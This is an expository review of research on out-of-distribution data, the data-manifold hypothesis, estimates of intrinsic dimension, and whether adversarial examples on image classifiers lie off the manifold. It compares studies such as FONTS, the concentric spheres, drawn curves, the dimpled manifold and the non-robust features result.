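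He then used the 16-number version to compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training image. Distance better predicted whether the network would classify a test image correctly, while the effect of hull membership was unreliable across networks and datasets. The network was likely to classify an image correctly if it was close to a training image, even if it was just outside the hull, and more likely to misclassify an image far from any training image, even if it was inside the hull. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives error rates for extrapolation in regression problems and finds that how far a model can safely extrapolate also depends on the regularity, roughly the smoothness, of the target function.

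### "Inside" and "outside" OOD data

A convex hull has no holes, so it can't represent a gap in the middle of the data. *Introducing 'Inside' Out of Distribution* (Lazebnik, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on the heights of men from Bolivia, who average 163.0 cm, and the Netherlands, who average 183.8 cm. Men from most other countries fall between these groups, where the model has little data.

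Lazebnik's definition works one feature at a time. If a detector flags a new value as OOD for that feature, the value is "inside" OOD when the training data contain both a smaller and a larger value, and "outside" OOD otherwise. One extreme training value can distort this. If 999 values lie between 0 and 1 and one lies at a million, a new value of 10 that the detector flags counts as inside. Lazebnik offers a stricter definition for such cases but used the simple one in his experiments.

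He generated artificial data tables with gaps in every feature, used a program to search for the best model for each table, and measured the error as the number of out-of-distribution features increased.

| Share of features that are OOD | All of them inside | All of them outside |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Half | 2.90 | 3.73 |
| All | 6.11 | 9.35 |

Outside OOD data raised the error more than inside OOD data, but both raised it greatly. Lazebnik describes these figures as errors relative to the average in-distribution error. The first row should then be 1, but it isn't, so the ordering is more trustworthy than the sizes. In classification, a mixture of inside and outside features did more harm than either kind alone. The journal version, *Introducing “Inside” out of distribution* (2026), also reports that outside OOD data does more damage on average.

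None of these experiments used photographs, and the definition doesn't transfer well to pixels. The region between each feature's smallest and largest training values is a box, which *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) calls the rectangle hull. Among a million photographs, nearly every pixel position will be completely black in one and completely white in another, so the box contains nearly every possible image, including OOD images such as static. The distinction between inside and outside the box could be more useful for learned features, whose training ranges don't necessarily cover every value they can take.

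### Why the support is too large or unknown

The *support* of a distribution is the smallest closed region that contains all its probability. It can have holes. It also satisfies Le Lan and Dinh's principle that a detector's output shouldn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a continuous invertible change of coordinates maps the old distribution's support to the new one's.

The support may include every possible image, in which case defining in-distribution by the support can't limit a safety claim. A Gaussian has positive density at every point, so its support is the whole space. The same is true of a normalizing flow that maps all of pixel space onto a Gaussian. If camera noise is Gaussian, however weak, every combination of pixel values has some probability of occurring in a photograph. All eight example images are then in-distribution, and so is static.

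Even if the true support is smaller, nobody can tell from the training images where it ends. Suppose a source of photographs has a limited support, and someone replaces one photograph in a billion with a random draw from all possible images. The support now contains every image, but the chance that ImageNet's training set contains any such replacement is about 0.13%. The support could also be very small. A sample of ImageNet's size, drawn from a distribution spread evenly over only 10^15 images, would almost never contain a repeat. That distribution's support could include every training image and leave out almost any new image you choose.

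Estimating the support requires an extra assumption, such as a minimum density inside it or a limit on how irregular its edge can be. A common method is to accept any image within a distance r of a training image. Lazebnik's detector similarly rejects a point if its average distance to its nearest neighbours exceeds the width of the largest cluster in the training data. Yousefzadeh's measurements show how much r affects which images are accepted. At r = 700, no CIFAR-10 training image is within r of any other, so each counts as in-distribution only because it is itself in the training set.

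A larger r has a different drawback. Suppose two photographs are each a distance s from the grey square and differ from it in unrelated ways. They are then about 1.41s apart, so any r large enough to include one photograph in the region around the other also includes the grey square.

### Estimating the dimension of the data manifold

The manifold hypothesis is a stronger assumption. *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality* (2026) states it as the claim that natural images concentrate near a union of low-dimensional manifolds. A *manifold* is a possibly curved surface that looks flat when you zoom in far enough, and its *intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position on it locally. If you photograph a dog on a turntable under a dimmable lamp, two numbers, the angle and the brightness, determine each picture, so the pictures form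 a two-dimensional surface in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The surface is curved, since averaging two views gives a double exposure instead of the view halfway between them.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats two common arguments for the manifold hypothesis. The first is that small changes in contrast or brightness turn one natural image into another, and the second is that random pixel values almost never form a meaningful picture. The second argument shows that natural images are rare, but not that they lie on a surface, because a region can be a tiny part of pixel space without being a surface.

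To estimate the dimension, they used how quickly neighbours accumulate around a point. On a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours, on a flat sheet it quadruples it, and in d dimensions it multiplies it by 2^d. Let T_j(x) be the distance from image x to its j-th nearest neighbour. The estimate at x is

m_k(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(T_k(x)/T_j(x)) ]⁻¹,

where the sum runs from j = 1 to k − 1. If the three nearest neighbours are at distances 2, 5 and 10, the estimate is 0.9. If they are at 8, 9 and 10, it is 6.1, because nearly equal distances are typical of high dimensions. Pope and colleagues averaged the bracketed quantity over all the images before inverting it.

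| Dataset | Values per image | Estimate with k = 3 | Estimate with k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 43 |

They tested the method on artificial images of basenjis, a breed of dog, from a generator controlled by 128 numbers. When ten of the numbers could vary and the rest were fixed, the estimates were near 10. But with k = 20, the estimates were 28 for 32 free numbers, 32 for 64 and 31 for 128. The number of free numbers is only an upper limit on the dimension, so the set of generated images might really have had about 30 dimensions.

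Their noise experiment suggests that the method also underestimates dimension. Adding noise with 2,560 independent directions to CIFAR-10 should have made the dimension at least 2,560, but the estimates were between 136 and 197. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) explains that distance-based estimates are too low in high dimensions because a point's nearest neighbours are spread over a sizable part of the data.

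Other methods give very different estimates. Pope and colleagues estimated the dimension of CIFAR-10 as 7, 11 and 96 using three alternatives, though they considered all three unreliable on such images. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a diffusion-based method gave dimensions of 66 for the handwritten digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and that the nearest-neighbour estimates were far too low. The evidence still favours a dimension far below the number of pixels, but it does not support a specific value such as 43.

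In Pope and colleagues' experiments, networks needed more training images to reach a given accuracy when the intrinsic dimension was higher, while enlarging the images without adding new variation had little effect on the number needed. But we can't tell from a manifold's dimension where the manifold is, or whether a particular image lies on it. The answer also depends on which manifold we mean. A photograph of the unlisted animal may lie on a manifold of all photographs but not on a manifold of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

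### The thickness problem

Even if we knew the exact surface, almost no real photograph would lie on it. Sensor noise changes each pixel value slightly, and rounding to whole numbers and compression add further errors. These errors point in far more directions than the surface has. A usable definition therefore counts an image as in-distribution if its distance from the surface is at most some tolerance τ.

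Small changes add up over 150,528 values. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 brightness levels out of 255 moves an image about 2 × √150,528 ≈ 776 units. If an adversarial perturbation also changes every value by one level, at right angles to both the surface and the noise, that distance rises to about 868.

With a tolerance of 800, the noisy photograph counts as in-distribution and the perturbed one does not. But a photograph taken in dimmer light might have noise of 3 levels, which puts it about 1,164 units from the surface. If we raise the tolerance to 1,200 to include it, the perturbed photograph counts as in-distribution too. The results of experiments on whether adversarial examples leave the manifold therefore depend partly on the tolerance the experimenters chose.

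The dimension depends on scale for the same reason. A rope looks like a line from across a field but has visible thickness up close. Huang and colleagues note that short-range noise pushes dimension estimates up towards the number of pixels, and that comparing more distant neighbours reduces this effect. *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics* (2026) tested a diffusion-based method on robot arms, where the researchers could calculate the true dimension. The estimate was correct at low and moderate levels of added noise but wrong above a certain level. Nobody knows the true dimension for photographs, so researchers cannot check in this way which scale is right.

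## Whether adversarial examples lie off the data manifold

A held-out photograph of a dog and its adversarially perturbed copy look the same to a person, but a classifier may get only the original right. One common explanation is that the perturbation pushes the photograph off the data manifold, into a part of pixel space where training gives no reason to expect correct classifications. The classifier could then still be reliable in distribution despite the error. But if it makes the same kind of error on the manifold, it fails on images very close to ordinary inputs, and its test accuracy doesn't reflect those failures.

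### The formal definition

Let p(c | x) be the probability that a classifier gives to class c for an image x, whose correct class is c*. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define an adversarial attack as a search for a perturbation δ, a list of changes to the pixel values, such that

arg max_c p(c | x + δ) ≠ c* and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

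The first condition means the classifier's most probable class for the changed image is wrong, and the second limits the size of the change. Common measures of size are the largest change to any single value (the L∞ norm) and the straight-line distance between the two images (the L2 norm). The most common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8 levels out of 255 for each value.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images for which no such δ exists. Nobody can check this exactly, since each image has up to 17^3,072, or about 10^3,780, changed versions within the limit. Researchers run several strong search programs and count an image as safe if none of them finds such a δ, so the reported figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues studied a standard network that classified 94.78% of test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

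The definition doesn't mention a distribution, so it leaves open whether x + δ is in-distribution. It also allows δ = 0, so the misclassified dog image satisfies it without any change. Many experiments exclude such cases by attacking only images that the classifier gets right.

Researchers also assume that a change within the limit leaves the correct label alone. This is less safe for changes along the manifold, which can turn a handwritten 5 into a 6. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, therefore define an on-manifold adversarial example x̃ of an image with label y by

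f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′.

Here f is the classifier and p is the true distribution, so y must still be the most probable label after the change. Nobody can compute these probabilities for photographs.

### The off-manifold hypothesis

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, describe all natural images as lying on a single low-dimensional manifold. CIFAR-10 covers one part of it, and other datasets, such as CIFAR-100, cover other parts. On this view, a photograph of the unlisted animal is on the manifold but OOD, while the perturbed dog has probably left the manifold. A classifier's decision boundaries, the surfaces where its answer changes from one class to another, also extend through the rest of pixel space. An image may be far from every boundary when distance is measured along the manifold, but very close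 to one in a direction that leads off it.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, argue that adversarial examples must come from a different distribution, because models make far more errors on them than on test images. But a high error rate on a set of images doesn't show whether each image is in-distribution. Kindermans and Staats concede that "out-of-distribution" applies poorly to individual images, so they ask whether an image lies on the manifold.

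Finding adversarial images off the manifold is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since almost any change to the pixels would put them there. Two other predictions are more useful to test: attacks confined to the manifold should mostly fail, and training on images from the surrounding space should remove most adversarial errors.

### Letters with a known manifold

Stutz and colleagues built a dataset with a known manifold so that they could measure distance from it. The dataset, FONTS, consists of 28-by-28-pixel images that a program makes by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. They attacked a classifier by changing pixel values by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each adversarial image, they searched for the transformation of the same letter and typeface that came closest to it.

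The closest image on the manifold to each adversarial image was almost always the original test image. The distance to the manifold was therefore nearly equal to the length of the perturbation, which means the adversarial images had left the manifold almost at right angles. The result was the same on EMNIST, an extended version of MNIST, where the manifold near each image was approximated by a flat surface through its 50 nearest neighbours.

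But a random perturbation would also point almost entirely off the manifold. Six numbers control the transformation in FONTS, and each image has 784 pixels, so a random change keeps about √(1 − 6/784), or 99.6%, of its length after we remove the part along the manifold. With 50 directions, the figure is 97%. The measurements show that adversarial images leave the manifold, but not that the classifier is especially weak in the directions that lead off it.

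In their second, more informative experiment, they searched for errors only among the transformed letters, which kept the images on the manifold. Such errors existed but were much harder to find. As they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell along with the test error. The success rate of ordinary pixel attacks barely changed unless the training included adversarial images.

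Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, the kind that test error already measures. If so, more data from the training distribution should reduce on-manifold errors and leave most off-manifold errors in place. The FONTS results fit this prediction well. The results for real images are less certain, because the researchers had to learn the manifold with generative models. On CelebA faces, most of the supposedly on-manifold images weren't realistic.

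### Errors on a sphere

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found that a classifier can have errors on the manifold even when ordinary testing finds none. Their data lay on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task was to say which sphere a point was on. They trained a network on 50 million points, then tested it on 20 million others and saw no errors. A search that moved only along the sphere still found some. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error they found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

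A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close. It classifies a point by comparing the sum

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

with 1, where the z values are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the α values come from training. The network is perfect only if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of the α values were outside this range, but 20 million test points again revealed no errors. A typical point has small values in all 500 coordinates, so the sum averages the wrong α values together and comes out right. An error requires a point that lies unusually far along the bad directions.

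Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every classifier for this task. If a classifier is wrong on a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution. At n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises the limit only to 0.23. The reason is that each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only 1/√500 ≈ 0.045. Nearly all points therefore lie close to the equator, whichever direction we call north. Even if all the errors form a cap around one pole, the edge of that cap must come close to the equator to contain 1% of the sphere.

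This disproves the claim that adversarial examples must always lie off the manifold. But each sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, so only one direction at each point leads off it, whereas Pope and colleagues estimated that the supposed manifold of ImageNet photographs has only 26 to 43 dimensions in a space of 150,528. At n = 43, the formula would allow an average distance of 0.35 with a 1% error rate, and Gilmer and colleagues' search found no errors when they trained networks in fewer than 100 dimensions. On-manifold errors could thus be much farther from typical photographs than from typical points on these spheres, although the dimension estimates may be too low and photographs are not thought to form a sphere.

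### Drawn curves with unlimited training data

Kindermans and Staats wanted a task that people can do by eye and for which a program can generate images and compute correct labels. Their task is to decide whether a drawn curve crosses itself. In their main version, 1,200 numbers determine each curve. A program computes 100 points on the curve, works out the label from those points, and draws the curve in a 60-by-60-pixel image.

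A ResNet-34 network trained on 66 million images, with none repeated, classified 98.75% of new images correctly. The task isn't trivial, since the same network reached only 89.35% with about 33,000 training images. Many of the remaining errors were hard cases. In 53% of the errors, a very small change to the 1,200 numbers was enough to change the correct answer, compared with 6% of ordinary test images.

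Kindermans and Staats then attacked the network in two ways. When they changed pixels by a total L2 distance of 0.15, which is very hard to see, accuracy fell to 12.86%. Most of these errors were on curves no harder than average, so a person would find them inexcusable. When they changed only the 1,200 numbers, every image remained a properly drawn curve, and they recomputed the correct label each time. The strongest attack of this kind lowered accuracy only to 94.8%, and its errors tended to be on harder curves.

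The two attacks use different units, so a change of 0.15 in pixels can't be compared directly with a change in the curve's numbers. This matters less because Kindermans and Staats tried nine sizes of change to the numbers, the largest 256 times the smallest, and accuracy never fell below 94.8%. Larger changes were often less effective, which Kindermans and Staats explain by saying that these changes could alter the correct label or make the curve easier. But a search that allows larger changes can also make smaller ones, so the larger searches must have missed some errors. The true worst-case accuracy on the manifold is probably below 94.8%, though it would have to be far lower to match the pixel attack.

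### Widening the distribution with noise

The same researchers tested the other prediction by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every pixel during training. They describe this as inflating the manifold like a balloon, so that slightly perturbed images fall inside it. Accuracy under the pixel attack of size 0.15 rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. They calculate that the off-manifold hypothesis explains 92% of the successful attacks on the original network. Most of the remaining errors were on difficult curves.

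Under a geometric definition, adding noise to the training images changes which images are in-distribution, so the same perturbed curve can be outside the old training distribution and inside the new one. Under the typical-set definition, the perturbed curve is still outside. With 3,600 pixels, the noise has an average length of 0.08 × 60 = 4.8 and varies little, so almost every noisy training image was between 4.6 and 5.0 away from its clean original, while the perturbed curve is only 0.15 away. The network therefore learned to handle a region that its training images surrounded but almost never entered. The improvement might come from a general smoothing of the network's outputs, which would help whether or not the manifold is the right way to describe the problem.

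The remedy also became less effective as the images grew.

| Test | 60 × 60 pixels | 120 × 120 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images, ordinary training | 98.75% | 99.59% |
| Strongest on-manifold attack, ordinary training | 94.8% | 98.62% |
| Pixel attack of size 0.15, noise training | 92.84% | 96.50% |
| Pixel attack with the same change per pixel, noise training | 92.84% | 88.52% |

The last row doubles the size of the attack for the larger images, because they have four times as many pixels. On-manifold errors became rarer at the higher resolution, but noise training left more errors under an attack of equal strength per pixel. Kindermans and Staats point out that the volume around the manifold grows exponentially with the size of the attack, so training may need even more data to cover it. They don't expect noise training to work at any scale. They also note that it was much less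 effective in earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and predict that a larger and cleaner ImageNet would still have adversarial examples.

### On-manifold attacks on photographs

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, report almost the opposite result for real images. They attacked classifiers by changing a generative model's inputs instead of changing pixels directly, and treated all the generator's outputs as on-manifold. They compared standard classifiers with *adversarially trained* ones, whose training included images with adversarial pixel changes. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy under each attack.

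| Dataset | Standard, pixel attack | Standard, generator attack | Adversarially trained, pixel attack | Adversarially trained, generator attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.92% | 10.74% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.39% | 3.41% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | 0.00% | 0.26% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Xiao and colleagues say that on-manifold attacks are more effective against both standard and adversarially trained classifiers. For standard classifiers, this table supports that claim only on CIFAR-10, where the difference is two percentage points. The results for adversarially trained classifiers are much clearer. Training against pixel changes gave little protection against the generator's images, and vice versa. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained against generator attacks was only 3.21% accurate under a pixel attack.

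The researchers acknowledge that a generator attack can make large changes to the pixels. The attacked image may no longer be a slight variation on the original, and it's hard to be sure its correct label is the same. The comparison in the table is therefore partly between small changes and large ones.

Their second method avoids this problem. For each CIFAR-10 class, they ranked 3,072 perpendicular directions by how much the training images vary along them. With all perturbations limited to the same L2 size, attacks along the 500 directions of greatest variation reduced a standard classifier's accuracy to 12%, compared with 22% for the 500 directions of least variation. If the high-variation directions run along the manifold, changes that stay on it reduced accuracy more than changes of the same size that leave it.

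But these 500 directions span a flat surface, and the supposed manifold is curved. The flat surface contains double exposures of training images, for example, which the manifold should exclude. The experiment shows that the classifier was more sensitive to patterns common in its training images, but not that the attacked images remained natural photographs.

### The dimpled-manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes an explanation for why off-manifold errors are so close to ordinary images. In a simplified picture, all the images lie on a horizontal sheet halfway up a box, in alternating clusters of red and blue. When Shamir and colleagues trained a small network on such data, its decision boundary was nearly horizontal, rather than forming the vertical walls we might expect between the colours. It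 lay close to the sheet, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones.

In the dimpled manifold model, training has two phases. In the *clinging* phase, which is usually fast, the decision boundary moves close to the image manifold. In the slower *dimpling* phase, the boundary bends gently so that each training example is on the correct side. Bending is easier if the network's output changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the manifold, since shallow dimples are then enough.

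The dimpled manifold model would explain several odd properties of adversarial examples. A classifier can relabel a cat image as "guacamole" after a tiny move off the data manifold and across the decision boundary, even though real pictures of guacamole are far away along the manifold. The perturbation looks like noise rather than guacamole because it doesn't point towards any real picture. Adversarial training would deepen the dimples in the boundary, so an attack would have to move the image further.

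Shamir and colleagues tested the model on MNIST and on two classes each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder and measured how far they had to move an image to change the network's answer. Moves that avoided the manifold's directions were at most 3% longer than unrestricted ones, while moves along the manifold were about four to six times as long.

This is weaker support than it looks, because random directions would give similar numbers. Over such short distances, the network's output is almost linear, as the researchers assume, so the distance needed is inversely proportional to the slope in the permitted directions. If the steepest direction were random in a space of n dimensions, the network's slope along a k-dimensional surface would be smaller than its full slope by a factor of about √(n/k), because the surface covers only k of the n directions.

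| Dataset | Distance along the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | Value expected for a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The network favoured off-manifold directions more than chance would predict only on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues' test with ranked directions controls for the number of directions by comparing two sets of 500, and the network was more sensitive to the high-variation set. The test is therefore better evidence about which directions a network is most sensitive to, and it counts against the dimpled-manifold model, at least if the high-variation directions are a fair approximation of the manifold.

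The autoencoder is another weak point. Shamir and colleagues report that its reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.88 away from the originals, whereas an adversarial perturbation had a length of about 0.3. The mean squared error they also report implies a gap of only about 0.55, but by either figure, ordinary test images were further from the learned manifold than adversarial perturbations moved them. The autoencoder may give a rough idea of the manifold's directions, but it is too inaccurate to show whether a particular image is on the manifold.

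The evidence for the two phases comes mainly from the low-dimensional examples. For CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues measured the average distance from test images to the decision boundary during training. This distance fell in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated, as the model predicts, but it was already small at the start. In high dimensions, a boundary may not need to follow the manifold closely to be near almost every image.

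### How much of pixel space a class occupies

Salvatore and colleagues propose an explanation of adversarial examples that doesn't require knowing where the data manifold lies. They define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as all the images the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they estimate that each class's perceptual manifold extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images of that class. If the "cat" manifold extends in nearly every dimension, any photograph of a dog is likely to be close to it.

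They illustrate this by calculating the distance from a random point to a random ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. With D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions and about 50 for one that has them all. As this account predicts, robust accuracy was higher in networks whose class regions had fewer dimensions, across 18 networks.

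The figure of 3,060 may reflect how Salvatore and colleagues sample a class region. They start from random static and change it until the network is confident. If a small change is enough, the samples are still mostly static, which already varies in every dimension. The high dimension may then mean only that almost any image of static is close to one the network confidently labels "cat". This would also explain part of the correlation with robust accuracy, because a more robust network requires larger changes to the static. The result still matters for the off-manifold hypothesis, since it shows how many images far from any photograph a network will label with confidence. It doesn't show whether errors on natural images are rare.

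### Substitutes for the manifold of photographs

The results for letters, spheres and curves were clear because the researchers knew the manifold and could compute the correct label of any point on it. The manifold of photographs is unknown, so each group substitutes a different surface. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues used an autoencoder with 128 dimensions, Xiao and colleagues' smallest flat surface had 500, and Pope and colleagues' highest nearest-neighbour estimate of the manifold's dimension was 26. A random perturbation would have about 1% of its squared length along a surface of 26 dimensions, 4% along one of 128 and 16% along one of 500. The same perturbed photograph can therefore count as almost entirely off one surface and partly along another. Defences built on the off-manifold hypothesis have a poor record, which Kindermans and Staats attribute to the difficulty of learning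 a good manifold.

Diffusion models could in principle do better. *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) shows why, for data that lie exactly on a smooth manifold M. Let h be the amount of noise, and let s(x) be the *score*, the direction in which the log-density of the noisy data rises fastest, with a length equal to its slope. Then

x + h·s(x) = Π_M(x) + O(h),

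where Π_M(x) is the point on M nearest to x, and the last term shrinks with the noise. Removing a little noise is thus almost the same as moving an image to the nearest point on the manifold, and the length of that move would measure how far off the manifold the image was. But this requires an accurate score at very low noise, which is also the scale at which sensor noise keeps real photographs off any exact surface.

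Researchers have mostly used diffusion models for *purification*, which adds a moderate amount of noise to an attacked image and then removes it. If purification simply returned the image to the point where it left the manifold, the result would be close to the clean photograph. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that purified CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images were about four or five times as far from the clean images, in L2 distance, as the attacked images were. The purified image may well be a natural picture, but this distance is weak evidence of whether the attacked image was off the manifold.

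*NatADiff* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate images that classifiers get wrong. It steers them towards the regions where two classes meet, in the hope that they will still look natural. To check that the images fall there, the researchers mapped a ResNet-50 classifier's features in two dimensions for 12 pairs of classes. But the attacks had targeted that same classifier, so the maps show how it represents the images and can't independently confirm that the images are on the manifold of photographs.

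Another option is to look for the manifold in a network's features. *GeoDetect* (2026) tested this on photographs from ImageNetV2 using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Adversarial images had unusually large feature values in directions that clean images rarely use, which fits the idea that they leave the manifold of clean features. But the attack is designed to change those features, so a small change in pixels can cause a large change in them. The perturbed dog could be clearly off the manifold in CLIP's features while its pixels differ from the original by less than ordinary camera noise.

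## Adversarial and natural errors without leaving the distribution

According to explanations based on the data manifold, adversarial examples lie in a special part of pixel space. According to a rival view, they are ordinary errors that lie close to correctly classified images, where a deliberate search can find them but random testing almost never does. If this is right, a classifier's error rate should indicate roughly how close its nearest errors are. Similar errors should appear in unaltered photographs and in images from a known distribution, so an image could be both adversarial and in-distribution.

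### From an error rate to the nearest error

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) connects adversarial examples to classifiers' errors on noisy images. Suppose we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the n pixel values of a correctly classified image x₀. Suppose also that the correct label stays the same, and that the classifier goes from right to wrong at a flat boundary a distance d from x₀.

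Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. This part equals σZ, where Z is a single standard Gaussian number, because the noise has the same spread in every direction. The error rate on noisy copies of x₀ is therefore

μ = P(σZ > d) = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ is the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution. Solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

For an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is about 2.33σ away, however many pixels the image has. The typical length of the noise is about σ√n, where n is the number of values in the image. For an image with 150,528 values, this is 388σ, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Spread evenly over the image, the change that reaches this error would alter each value by only 0.006σ. The classifier still correctly classifies 99% of noisy copies because almost all of the noise's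 length runs parallel to the boundary.

### How closely real networks fit the formula

A neural network's boundary isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they measured the σ at which the classifier got 1% of noisy copies wrong. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most favours a wrong answer, while keeping the total change within a limit. Most results were close to the formula's prediction. However, each plotted point was the median of 50 images, which can hide large differences between images.

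One photograph of a panda shows how large these can be. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and noise of σ = 0.08, the classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would have been given that label.

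These distances also affect which errors ordinary testing can find. If the boundaries are flat and a camera adds noise of 2 brightness levels out of 255, the noise would produce the poodle error about once in 10^128 photographs and the indri error about once in 900. Both errors are much closer to the original than a typical noisy photograph is, but a test set could realistically reveal only the indri error.

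Adversarially trained networks fit the formula less well. On CIFAR-10, the nearest errors the search found for such a network were further away than the formula predicts. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations but was only 78.2% accurate in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to resist small changes by using a threshold to turn pixels black or white, which makes its boundary far from flat.

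The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related bound for error regions of any shape. If the classifier gets a fraction μ < ½ of noisy copies wrong, the median distance from a *noisy copy* to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary reaches this limit. The five models that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to it, so they could become much more robust on noisy images only by getting fewer noisy copies wrong.

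This guarantee doesn't cover the clean photograph itself, because almost no noisy copies fall close to it. It also starts from errors on noisy images, which are OOD under the literal definition if the training photographs are clean. The result therefore helps explain adversarial examples, but it doesn't prove that they are in-distribution.

### Small changes that nobody searched for

If errors are this close, some small changes should cause them without any search. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that the same one-pixel change, applied to every image, fooled modern networks 30% of the time. Some versions of the experiment shrank a photograph and placed it inside a larger frame. The networks hadn't seen images framed this way in training, so the images may have been OOD before anyone shifted them. *Lost in Translation*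 (2024) found that small, realistic shifts still affect newer models. One such shift substantially changed the probability that DINOv2 gave to the correct label "golf ball".

Ford and colleagues accidentally found a similar failure. A classifier trained on noisy images was 57% accurate on ImageNet photographs with heavy added noise, but only 10% accurate on the published version of this test, where JPEG compression had left differences that people find hard to see. In one case, its prediction changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%.

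### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the decision boundary runs so close to correctly classified images because classifiers rely on patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse.

They define a *feature* as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

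E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.

It is *robustly* useful if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted change δ:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second. For example, suppose a faint pattern of lighter and darker pixels is 0.5 brightness levels stronger than average in pictures of dogs and 0.5 levels weaker in pictures of cats, while each pixel value has independent noise of 10 levels. Nobody could see the pattern, but averaging over 3,072 values reduces the noise to 0.18 levels, so a classifier could use it to tell dogs from cats 99.7% of the time. An attacker could reverse the pattern by changing every value by one level.

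To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one on the list.
3. Perturb the image slightly, with an L2 size of at most 0.5, so that the classifier assigns it to the target class.
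4. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images and test it on the original, unaltered test set.

(With random targets, the chosen class is occasionally the true one.)

Under the fixed rule, every image that looks like a dog has the label "frog". A network that learned what dogs look like from this set would call the dogs in the test set frogs. The new network classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was 63.3% with random targets and 95.3% with normal training. The new network must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in unaltered photographs.

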